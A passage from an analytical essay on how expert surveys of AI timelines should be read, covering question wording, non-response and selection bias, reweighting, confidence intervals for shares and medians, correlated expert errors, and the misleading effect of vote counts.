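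Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She compared the question to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate's chance of winning, which might be 70% or 90%. She also asked what a respondent should enter if they see a 51% chance of an unmistakable technological upheaval by 2030 and a 49% chance of no meaningful progress. That person might enter 100% because the upheaval is the likelier outcome, or 51% because that is its probability, and the question's wording doesn't make clear which is correct.

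Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied in the comments below the post, though not officially for the institute. He defended choosing a question that the institute can score. He immediately agreed that the results needed the words "best matching", but still defended presenting them as probabilities. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report's wording.

The new wording matches the question, but the data are still ambiguous. Some panelists probably entered shares of votes and others entered probabilities, and nobody can now tell which answers are which. The 23% is therefore weak evidence about the chance of rapid progress. It could be too high if panelists expected a few colleagues to vote for "rapid" whatever happened, or too low if they expected the panel to be slow to recognise rapid progress.

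Asking respondents about each other's views makes sense when a survey is studying opinion itself. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". The answers show how much agreement researchers think there is, and are unlikely to be misread as forecasts of when HLMI will exist.

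### A choice of three scenarios

A second weakness of the LEAP question is that it gave panelists no option below "slow". If AI stayed at its 2025 level until 2030, "slow" would still be the best match, so the 28% covers complete stagnation as well as the scenario described. Similarly, "rapid" also covers any progress faster than the rapid scenario.

Bouchard argued that the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, and that offering it as the minimum could raise respondents' expectations. It included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, whereas forecasters on Metaculus expected a reliable general household robot only in mid-2032. This is a fair objection, but a limited one, because robots were one item in a long description and a world without them could still match "slow" best. Murphy replied that other people had complained of the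 opposite, that the slow scenario had already come true. His reply makes it less clear that the minimum was too high. It also means that panelists who predicted votes for "slow" had very different worlds in mind.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, doubted that the format had distorted the answers much. He argued that a strong effect should have produced a mismatch with LEAP's other questions, and that respondents would have given "slow" more weight if they had found it demanding. Bouchard answered that measuring a framing effect requires more than one version of a question, just as a drug trial requires a control group. She is right. If ESPAI had used only the fixed-years form, 2057 would have looked like a sensible date, and nothing in the answers would have revealed that another form gave 2040. But the size of the effect in LEAP is still unknown, and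 it could be small.

Murphy's best defence of the three options is that a longer list of scenarios would tire respondents and make their answers worse. Still, one more option would have added little burden, and Tereick agreed that the question could have included progress slower than all three scenarios. Another solution is to ask for the chance that AI will be *at least* as capable as each scenario describes. Someone who answers 85% for slow, 40% for moderate and 10% for rapid then gives a 15% chance to progress slower than the slow scenario. In its spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would occur, so they could express doubt by naming a distant date.

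### Allowing for the form

When a survey result matters to a decision, the reader should first find the exact question, including the instructions and the permitted answers. A press release or summary isn't enough, since the institute's own summary of LEAP described a different question from the one it had asked. The reader should then check whether the organisers tried more than one version of the question and assigned the versions at random. If they did, the results for each version should appear next to the combined figure.

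An official who wants the chance of full automation by 2043, 20 years after the 2023 survey, can set out the median answers like this:

| Chance within 20 years | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL | Below 10% | 2% |

The top row gives a range of 30% to 50% for HLMI. Nothing in the survey shows that one form is more accurate than the other, so the official can use 40% as a working figure but should test the decision at both 30% and 50%. If the same policy makes sense at both, the form of the question doesn't matter for that decision. The bottom row gives much lower figures because respondents expect FAOL much later than HLMI. Anyone who treats the two definitions as equivalent has to extend the range down to 2%.

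This range is separate from a survey's margin of error, which shows how much the result might change with a different random sample of respondents and shrinks as the sample grows. If AI Impacts had asked ten times as many people the same two forms of the question, each group's date would have been more precise, but the two dates would probably still have been about 17 years apart.

Many surveys used only one form of the question. Müller and Bostrom gave respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the matching years, and the median answer was 2040, about 27 years after the survey. If asking about fixed years had doubled that interval, as it did for HLMI in ESPAI, the median would have been in the late 2060s. This adjustment is rough, since the interval to the 10% date for FAOL changed by only a quarter, but it is more realistic than assuming that the form made no difference.

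## Who answered and who did not

Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so survey organisers choose a rule for who counts as one, list the people who meet it, look up their addresses, send invitations and wait for replies. They lose people at every step. If the people they lose expect AI to arrive earlier or later than the people who remain, the combined date shifts, even if the questions are good.

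### Three lists of experts

ESPAI's sampling frame, the list from which its organisers draw participants, consists of people who published the previous year at the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Anyone can check this rule, and it stops the organisers from picking people whose opinions they like. But it counts a student with one accepted paper as much as the head of a laboratory, and it omits engineers who build the largest models at companies but publish nothing. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the 2023 list also left out the leading conferences on AI ethics.

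O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed a wider group of researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They collected the names of 165,226 authors from 43,325 articles posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The list includes scientists who only apply AI tools in other fields, and social scientists who study AI. A quarter of the respondents had jobs that did not mostly involve AI. The UCL team asked about worries rather than dates, so its survey has no median year to compare with ESPAI's.

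The narrowest of the three lists was the attendee list of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers polled the attendees in February 2026 and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. They defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than human workers. The median year by which respondents gave AGI an even chance was 2033, and the middle half of the answers lay between 2031 and 2036.

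People who expect AGI in the distant future have less reason to make a career of its dangers, so few of them would attend such a meeting. The poll therefore can't show what AI researchers in general believe. The attendees may still be right, and many of them have probably thought about the question for longer than most researchers. But their agreement with each other is weak evidence, because a shared concern brought them to the meeting. Selection is only part of the reason their date is earlier than ESPAI's 2024 dates of 2042 and 2098. The summit's definition also exempts the hardest tenth of jobs, and its poll took place 14 months later.

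### From invitations to answers

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Among the recipients, 3,270 opened the survey, 2,778 answered at least one question, and 2,650 finished. The published response rate of 15% is the number who answered at least one question divided by the number of working addresses.

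| | ESPAI 2023 | ESPAI 2024 | UCL survey 2024 | Summit poll 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 20,066 | 19,874 | 99,516 | Not given |
| Started or answered | 2,778 | 2,052 | 7,595 | Not given |
| Analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 | 4,260 | 59 |
| Analysed, as a share of those invited | 14% | 8% | 4% | Unknown |

AI Impacts reports a 15% response rate for its own survey, ESPAI, and 4% for the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, report 7.6% because they counted everyone who started it. The 4% matches the share whose answers they analysed. Neither UCL figure is comparable with ESPAI's 15%, which leaves out dead addresses and includes people who didn't finish. Dividing finished questionnaires by all invitations gives 13% for ESPAI and 5% for UCL, so ESPAI's response rate was about two and a half times UCL's, rather than the nearly four times that AI Impacts' figures suggest.

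AI Impacts also criticises the UCL team for excluding 20% of the completed questionnaires. According to the UCL paper, the team kept only respondents who had ticked a consent box. In its own 2024 round, AI Impacts dropped a larger share, 472 of 2,052 respondents, because it had invited them by mistake, as Portfolio reports. It was right to drop them, but the mistaken invitations that went unanswered are still included in the 19,874, so the true response rate for 2024 is uncertain.

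### Why a larger sample does not cure a biased one

Low response rates are normal for surveys like these. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys with a median response rate of 26%, which suggested about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. A low rate does no harm if the people who stay silent hold the same views as those who answer. For an average, the non-response bias is:

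bias = share who did not answer × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

In a hypothetical survey, respondents give HLMI an average 50% chance of arriving by some date, and nonrespondents would have given it 40%. With a response rate of 15%, the survey's average is too high by 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points. With a response rate of 4%, it is too high by 9.6 points. Raising the response rate from 4% to 15% therefore removes only about one point of bias, unless it also brings in people with different views. When response rates are this low, the bias depends far more on how much respondents' and nonrespondents' views differ than on the response rate.

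The bias from non-response doesn't depend on the number of respondents. Suppose that 40% of a field expects HLMI by 2045, and that 20% of these people answer a survey, compared with 10% of their colleagues. If the organisers invite 1,000 people, they receive 80 answers from the first group and 60 from the second, so 57% of respondents expect HLMI by 2045. If they invite 100,000, they receive 8,000 and 6,000 answers, and the share is the same. The larger survey has a smaller margin of error, but its result is still 17 points too high.

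Organisers still advertise the size of their surveys. AI Impacts lists size first among ESPAI's strengths, and the UCL team believes its survey is the largest of AI researchers so far. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a notice on AI Impacts' website, calls the 2024 round the largest at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

### Do interested people answer more often?

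Critics of ESPAI suspect that people with strong views about advanced AI are more likely to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions and declined because many of them reflected the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. Mitchell ignored her invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do extra work. She guessed that the people who reply get less email or are keen to be heard, and so tend to be junior. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern about forecast dates, because surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

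Self-selection can go with very large differences in answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from ESPAI about the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for ESPAI's researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, whereas ESPAI's organisers write to people by name. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, because the wording, answer format and date also differed.

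In reply to the critics, AI Impacts argues mostly about risk, and its arguments differ in how well they carry over to dates.

The survey's invitation didn't mention risk and gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". That made it hard for people to choose to take part out of fear of extinction, but it strongly suggested that the survey was about timing. The invitation also linked to earlier rounds, including the 2016 paper, whose abstract is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones. Researchers who are excited by forecasts of human-level AI, or who find them silly, could have decided whether to respond on that basis. The invitation therefore does little to protect the date forecasts from selection bias.

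Payment carries over better to surveys on other topics, because money attracts people who don't care about the topic. In 2023, AI Impacts offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. But $50 probably means more to a student than to a well-paid company researcher, so payment may reduce the bias toward people who care about the topic while adding to the overrepresentation of students.

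Few people dropped out, even when asked for dates. The question respondents skipped most often was about when machines could replace AI researchers, and 90% of those who saw it answered. AI Impacts adds that if the content put many people off, more of them would have left on seeing it. That is a fair inference about people who opened the survey, 15% of whom left without answering anything, but it is much weaker for the 82% of people with working addresses who never opened it.

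AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about these subjects. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, so enthusiasts for forecasting made up a small part of the sample. AI Impacts looked separately at the risk estimates of people who had given the social impacts of such machines little or no thought. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole group. AI Impacts doesn't make the same comparison for dates. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could calculate the HLMI date without the people who had thought most about it, which would be the most useful check on this charge.

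### Measured differences in 2023

Opinions of people who didn't answer are unknown, but some facts about them are on their web pages. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, chosen at random, and compared them:

| Group | Participation | Reported link with the HLMI date |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | None |
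| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | None |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | No significant difference |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier |

Mitchell was right that senior people answer less. Predicted dates didn't differ significantly by citation count, but each citation group had only 53 to 63 people, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, good or bad, but they were only about one in ten of those invited, so their low participation can't have changed the overall result much.

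The difference between regions is large enough to correct for. About 39% of the respondents who gave an HLMI date and a region had taken their first degree in Asia. If such people were 84% as likely to respond as the average, their true share of the field is 39/0.84, or about 46%. Raising their weight by seven percentage points moves the combined date earlier by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, which is less than ten months. This calculation is rough, because median years don't average exactly and because the 84% is based on where people live now, while the 11 years is based on where they studied. The correction is still much smaller than the 17-year gap between the answers to ESPAI's two question forms.

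These comparisons support AI Impacts' view that the sample isn't badly distorted, but only for publicly available traits such as sex, region and seniority. Researchers who share those traits can still differ greatly in how seriously they take human-level AI, and that difference may determine who replies.

### Researchers at frontier companies

The most important missing group may be researchers at frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable models. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round think these researchers are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the six venues. Many never get onto the list of names, so payments and reminders can't recruit them. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't reveal the shortage either, since both groups come from the same list.

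Company researchers' views seem to differ from those of other experts. The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers were. Portfolio also cites a LEAP finding that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Neither result shows when the missing researchers expect these capabilities, and executives aren't typical of their staff. But if company researchers do expect faster progress, leaving them out makes the survey's dates too late, whereas Sarma and colleagues suspect that the dates are too early.

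If a group is underrepresented among respondents, an analyst who knows its true share of the field can correct for this by reweighting. Suppose a survey has 200 respondents, of whom 10 (5%) work at frontier companies. Those 10 give HLMI an average chance of 60% by 2040, and the other 190 give it 30%. The overall average is 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 30, or 31.5%. If company researchers make up 20% of the field, the corrected average is 0.20 × 60 + 0.80 × 30, or 36%. Each company researcher now counts four times as much as before, and everyone else counts about 0.84 times as much.

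The correction assumes that the ten company researchers who replied are representative of their colleagues who did not. If the ten were unusually bullish and their colleagues would have averaged 45%, the right figure is 33% and the reweighted one is too high. If no company researcher had replied, there would be no answers to reweight.

An analyst can calculate how far a missing group could move the median without knowing the group's views. Suppose 80 people answer, with a median of 2047, and 20 company researchers do not. If all 20 would have said "next year", their answers would come first in date order, and the median of all 100 would fall between the 30th and 31st of the answers received, say at 2040. If all 20 would have said "never", it would fall between the 50th and 51st, say at 2055. The median for all 100 people must therefore lie between 2040 and 2055.

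In general, if the missing group is a share *m* of everyone, the median can move as far as the position (0.5 − *m*)/(1 − *m*) in the sorted answers, or equally far in the other direction:

| Missing share of the whole group | Range of percentiles where the true median can lie |
|---|---|
| 5% | 47th to 53rd |
| 10% | 44th to 56th |
| 25% | 33rd to 67th |
| 50% or more | Anywhere |

In the fixed-years group of the 2023 survey, the median chance given to HLMI within 20 years was 30%, with 4% at the 15th percentile and 75% at the 85th. A missing group could move the median to 4% or 75% only if it made up about 41% of the whole field and its members all held views at that extreme. A missing tenth of the field could move it only to the 44th or 56th percentile of the answers received. But non-respondents were 85% of the people with working addresses, so in principle they could put the median anywhere,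 and ruling that out takes evidence about who they are.

### Which expertise bears on a date

How much these gaps matter depends on what the survey is for. An analyst who wants to report what AI researchers believe needs each part of the field represented in proportion to its size, so a target of 20% for company researchers makes sense if that is their share. In a forecast of when HLMI will arrive, a group's influence should depend on how much its members know about what will determine the date, rather than on its headcount.

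Company researchers have a clear advantage because they see systems before the public does. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for internal use. If they are right, outsiders' knowledge of what AI can do will become increasingly out of date. But company researchers' jobs, and often their shares, depend on rapid progress, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone assessing a technology in which they have a financial stake.

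Organisers can also define experts by what they have studied. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's results. Its 272 participants qualified through at least two years of work on AI risk or at least three substantive publications. That rule is sensible for ranking risks but would be weaker for forecasting dates, because someone can know a great deal about how AI discriminates or deceives without knowing how fast it will improve. Only 4% of the participants who named their type of employer worked at a frontier company, so this rule doesn't solve the shortage of frontier-company staff either.

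ESPAI's respondents know how current methods work and where they fail, which matters a lot when forecasting a few years ahead. To forecast HLMI, they also have to judge whether robots will master every physical task, whether machines will cost less than workers, and whether investors will keep paying for larger computers. None of the six venues specialises in robotics or economics, and most respondents hadn't thought about the date at length before the survey. Expertise in any of these subjects is also different from skill at forecasting. An organiser who wants a better forecast of HLMI would probably gain more from surveying a few dozen roboticists, chip specialists and economists, and reporting their answers separately, than from surveying another 10,000 machine-learning authors.

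## What a small sample can show

A survey of a few dozen roboticists, chip specialists and economists would leave out most people in those fields, and another few dozen might have answered differently. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If organisers repeated a survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure for the whole field. Expert surveys mostly report shares and medians, and the intervals for the two are calculated differently.

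### An interval for a share

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them (80%) counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The usual textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, giving 64% to 96%. This method works badly for small samples because it estimates the error from the sample itself. If all 25 had agreed, the estimated error would have been zero and the interval would have run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying no uncertainty about the thousands of researchers who weren't interviewed.

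The Wilson interval avoids this problem. The analyst considers every possible true share *p* and keeps those that could easily have produced the observed result, meaning that the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, with the error calculated from *p*. For an observed share *s* among *n* people, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

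For 20 of 25, this is (0.877 ± 0.175) ÷ 1.154, or about 61% to 91%. The interval extends further below 80% than above it because a share can't exceed 100%. If all 25 had agreed, the interval would be 87% to 100%. A random sample with 20 of 25 agreeing would support the claim that most researchers hold the view, but the true share could be anywhere from about three in five to nine in ten.

### An interval for a median date

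An analyst can find a likely range for the field's median date by sorting the answers. With nine randomly chosen respondents, the range from the 2nd to the 8th answer contains the true median about 96% of the time. Half the field would give a date before the true median and half a date after it, so each respondent is like a coin toss. The true median comes before the 2nd answer only if at most one of the nine respondents gives a date before the median. The chance of this is the same as the chance of getting at most one head in nine tosses, which is 10/512, or about 2%. There is also a 2% chance that the true median comes after the 8th answer.

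This is the order-statistic interval. With 25 answers it runs from the 8th to the 18th, again with about 96% confidence.

| Number of answers | 95% interval when 80% agree | Interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 2nd to 9th answer |
| 25 | 61% to 91% | 8th to 18th |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 40th to 61st |
| 1,500 | 78% to 82% | 712th to 789th |

Going from 25 answers to 100 roughly halves the interval for the share, from 30 percentage points to 16. Halving it again would take about 400 answers.

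### Nine experts and the year 2046

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade each other. In one question, participants forecast when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The median forecast was 2046 among experts on AI and 2060 among superforecasters, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute.

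Only nine AI experts answered, so the interval for their median runs from the second-earliest date to the second-latest. Hadshar summarizes the dates without listing them, but suppose they were 2030, 2033, 2037, 2041, 2046, 2055, 2065, 2085 and 2120. The median would be 2046, and the interval would run from 2033 to 2085. If the real answers were similarly spread, the 14-year gap between the experts and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance.

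The published table lists a range of 2029 to 2100 next to the experts' date, labeled a 90% confidence interval. The range appears instead to combine the years by which forecasters saw a 5% and a 95% chance of such a system, so it shows how unsure the experts said they were. With 9,000 experts, this range might be just as wide, but the confidence interval for their median would shrink to a small fraction of its width.

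Some of the tournament's figures come from even fewer people. Five AI experts gave a median chance of 46% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. With five answers, even the range from lowest to highest contains the true median only 94% of the time. In a follow-up survey, 23 AI experts gave AGI only a 20% chance by 2070, despite the extra 20 years. The follow-up defined AGI differently and offered no reward for accuracy. The superforecasters' figure also fell, from 21% by 2050 to 13% by 2070, so these changes probably explain part of the experts' drop. But with only five people in the earlier group, chance could explain much of the rest.

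### When the sample is not random

Both calculations assume random sampling, but Field and colleagues invited 182 people they had found through literature searches, workshops and personal referrals, and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Their search terms included "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and people who write about those subjects are more likely than other researchers to consider them urgent. The tournament's participants weren't a random sample either, because they had chosen to spend months on forecasting.

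For a hand-picked group, the interval shows only how uncertain the result would be if recruitment had been perfect, so it is mainly useful for showing that a sample is too small. If a decision depends on whether 65% or 85% of the field holds a view, 25 people are too few even with perfect recruitment, because the interval of 61% to 91% includes both figures.

### Twelve forecasts and two papers

Small groups of forecasters raise a further problem when there are few outcomes to check their forecasts against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data becomes unreliable. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and computing power for experiments to work on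 each question. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

Before the experiment, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that an agent would write a paper the reviewers would rate at least a weak accept. The collaborators knew how the agents would work but not which research questions the agents would get. Their median estimate was 30%. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

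| Forecast chance of acceptance | Number of forecasters | Implied chance of two rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 2 | 81% or more |
| 20–30% | 5 | 49–64% |
| 40–60% | 4 | 16–36% |
| 95% | 1 | 0.25% |

The last column treats the two papers as independent, which makes the result 324 times as likely under a forecast of 10% as under one of 95%. But the agents used the same model and the same software, so the two rejections probably had the same cause. If they count as a single outcome, the ratio falls to 18, which is still strong evidence against the forecast of 95%.

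The two rejections barely distinguish the forecasts other than the 95%. They were only 1.7 times as likely if the acceptance rate was 10% as if it was 30%, or 1.3 times if they count as one outcome. If the true rate were 10%, it would take about 26 independent papers, on average, to favour 10% over 30% by 20 to 1, and each review takes an expert days. The Wilson interval for no acceptances in two attempts runs from 0% to 66%, which includes every forecast except the 95%. The rejections therefore don't show that the two most sceptical forecasters were the most skilled.

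The result has other limits. The collaborators weren't a sample of AI researchers in general, and one of them, David Africa, also graded one of the papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written both papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but they plan further tests with newer models, which might do better.

The forecasts do show how much informed people can disagree. The twelve forecasters worked on AI research, evaluation or policy, and were asked about existing systems and an experiment that was about to start. Their answers still ranged from 10% or less to 95%. That makes it less surprising that researchers disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive.

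### Why large samples also disappoint

A larger sample reduces the error from surveying only part of the field, but not the errors that the whole field shares. Experts read the same papers, watch the same systems improve and may overlook the same obstacle. If robots turn out to be much harder to build than nearly all of them think, their dates for HLMI will be too early, and averaging more of those dates won't correct the error.

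Let σ² be the variance of one expert's error, and let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors. When ρ is 0, knowing how far off one expert is tells us nothing about another. When ρ is 1, they all make the same mistake. The average of *n* forecasts has an error with variance:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The formula splits each error into a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a personal part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides the variance of the personal part by *n*, but leaves the shared part as it was. The result equals the variance for a smaller number of fully independent experts, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], known as the effective sample size:

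| Experts surveyed | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 20 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,500 | 94 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, averaging 1,500 experts is about as accurate as averaging 10 independent ones, and adding more experts can never raise that equivalent above 10. For example, if a single expert's date for HLMI has a standard error of 20 years, averaging 1,500 dates would reduce it to about six months if errors were independent, but only to 6.3 years at a correlation of 0.1. A random sample of 25 would reduce it to 7.4 years, so the other 1,475 experts would add very little to the forecast.

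Averaging still helps, because 6.3 years is much better than 20. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, noted that combined forecasts are often far more accurate than a randomly chosen individual's. Most of that gain comes from the first few dozen people. A large sample is worth the money for measuring opinion, for instance to learn whether 38% or 42% of researchers hold some view, or to compare regions and specialties.

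Nobody knows the value of ρ for HLMI. A survey shows how far experts' answers differ from each other, but a mistake they all share doesn't affect those differences. To estimate ρ, an analyst needs many similar questions with known outcomes. Wide disagreement doesn't show that ρ is low either, since people can give very different dates and still, on average, be decades too early.

ESPAI's results suggest that large groups can share substantial errors. Its combined dates for HLMI in 2022 and 2023 were 13 years apart, so whenever HLMI arrives, at least one of them will be off by six and a half years or more. The two forms of the 2023 question gave dates 17 years apart, so at least one of those will be off by eight and a half years or more. Each date rests on hundreds of answers, enough for individual errors to largely cancel. The remaining error must come mostly from influences that many respondents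 shared, such as the systems they had recently seen or the wording of the question.

Agreement between surveys is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The 2017 paper compared its respondents' median date for HLMI, 2057, with a separate survey by Toby Walsh, in which AI experts gave 2061 and roboticists 2065. Grace and colleagues concluded that their findings about expert opinion would also hold outside machine learning. That conclusion is reasonable, but Walsh's survey adds much less evidence about when HLMI will arrive than its size suggests, because his respondents knew largely the same facts as those in the 2017 paper.

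### A narrow interval around a wide spread

The narrow band around the average curve in graphs of ESPAI's results shows sampling error, but readers can easily mistake it for the uncertainty about HLMI. The analysts produced the 2016 band by bootstrapping. They drew respondents at random from those who had answered, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average curve. They did this 10,000 times. For each future year, the band covers the middle 95% of the probabilities on those curves.

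The band is therefore only a margin of error for the average curve. Answers on HLMI rose from 461 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023, which should make the 2023 band a little over half as wide as the 2022 band. Grace and colleagues warn in a caption that the band narrowed because the sample was larger, and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

The raw answers show the same contrast without any curves. In 2023, about 840 people estimated the chance of HLMI within 20 years, and according to Adamczewski their average answer was 35%. Since every answer lies between 0% and 100%, the 95% interval around that average can extend at most about three points in either direction. But the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%, so the average gives very little idea of what any particular researcher would say.

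Earlier graphs drew a random selection of individual curves behind the average, so readers could see that people disagreed but not by how much. Adamczewski replaced those curves with a shaded area covering the middle half of respondents. In his merged version of HLMI and FAOL, that area still runs from 25% to 100% for the year 2103. The shaded area shows disagreement better, and the bootstrap band could appear beside it with a clear label. Neither includes the error that all respondents share, so the real uncertainty about the date is wider than the bootstrap band, and nothing in the survey shows how much wider.

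### Finding arguments and possibilities

A small sample is much more useful for finding out which views exist than for measuring how common they are. If one researcher in ten holds a view, a random sample of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one person who holds it (1 − 0.9²⁵). If one in twenty holds it, the chance is still 72%. An organiser who hears an unfamiliar argument in an interview can then ask about it in a larger survey.

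Field and colleagues asked their early interviewees to suggest others who might disagree with them. Hand-picking people this way is good for hearing objections but poor for estimating what share of people hold a view. In the tournament, one team pointed out that war could halt AI research or speed it up through an arms race. For its HLMI question, ESPAI has respondents assume that no major disruption harms science, but the instructions don't cover a conflict that accelerates it. The team's argument reveals this gap in the question regardless of how many forecasters accept it.

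A single case can also show that something is possible. Of the eleven collaborators who answered Kirgis and colleagues' question about what would go wrong, nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors that it couldn't fix. But the agents repaired their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and a human had to patch only one software bug. These two runs show that agents can do this kind of engineering, though not how reliably. The two rejections are weaker evidence that agents can't write an acceptable paper, because a third attempt might have succeeded.

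## Why counting votes misleads

Newspapers often report expert opinion as a count, such as "most researchers expect this" or "three-quarters doubt it". If the experts gave probabilities, an analyst produces the count by thresholding, which means choosing a cut-off, usually 50%, and recording everyone above it as a yes and everyone below it as a no. Other surveys ask for a yes or no, so respondents do the thresholding in their heads. Either way, the count doesn't show how likely each expert thought the event was.

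### Seven votes to three

In a hypothetical panel, ten experts estimate the chance that machines will have some capability by 2040. Seven say 20% and three say 90%. The vote is 7 to 3 against, which sounds like a fairly firm no, but the average probability is 41%. In a second panel, all ten experts say 55%. The vote is 10 to 0 in favour, even though each expert sees a 45% chance that it won't happen.

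The size of a majority measures how many experts agree, not how probable they think the outcome is. Experts who are almost undecided can still vote unanimously, while a panel whose members are fairly sure can be divided.

Counts also follow changes of opinion badly. Suppose the divided panel answers twice more, and only the seven doubters change their minds:

| Survey | Seven experts | Three experts | Votes for and against | Average probability |
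|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 90% | 3 to 7 | 41% |
| Second | 45% | 90% | 3 to 7 | 58.5% |
| Third | 55% | 90% | 10 to 0 | 65.5% |

The average rises by 17.5 points between the first two surveys, while the vote stays the same. The average then rises by only 7 points, and the vote changes from a clear defeat to unanimity.

A reader who knows only the count can still work out the range of possible averages. Let *v* be the share of experts who give a probability of 50% or more. The average is lowest if those experts all say exactly 50% and the rest say 0%. It is highest if those experts all say 100% and the rest say just under 50%. The average must therefore lie between *v*/2 and (1 + *v*)/2. If 3 out of 10 experts give 50% or more, for example, the average could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. The range is always 50 percentage points wide, however lopsided the vote and however many experts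 take part.

### The choice of cut-off

A 50% cut-off isn't right for every purpose. If preparing for the capability is cheap, an official might want to prepare at any chance above 10%. All ten experts on the divided panel put the chance above 10%, so the panel that voted 7 to 3 against the event would vote 10 to 0 for preparing.

In real surveys, the impression a vote count gives can depend heavily on the cut-off. In the 2024 ESPAI, 1,489 researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Portfolio reports that 51% of them gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. A newspaper could accurately report either that most researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe or that three in four put it below 25%. The average estimate was 18.2%, but the two counts alone are consistent with any average between 9% and 37%.

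Some counts only restate the median. For example, Scientific American reported that half of the 2023 respondents put the same risk at 5% or more, which follows from the median answer of 5%.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. One question was how large a share of symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, AI would need to reason at a human level. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, but only 24.8% said three-quarters or more (AAAI, 2025). Moving the cut-off from half to three-quarters therefore turns a clear majority into a minority.

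### Doubts about scaling

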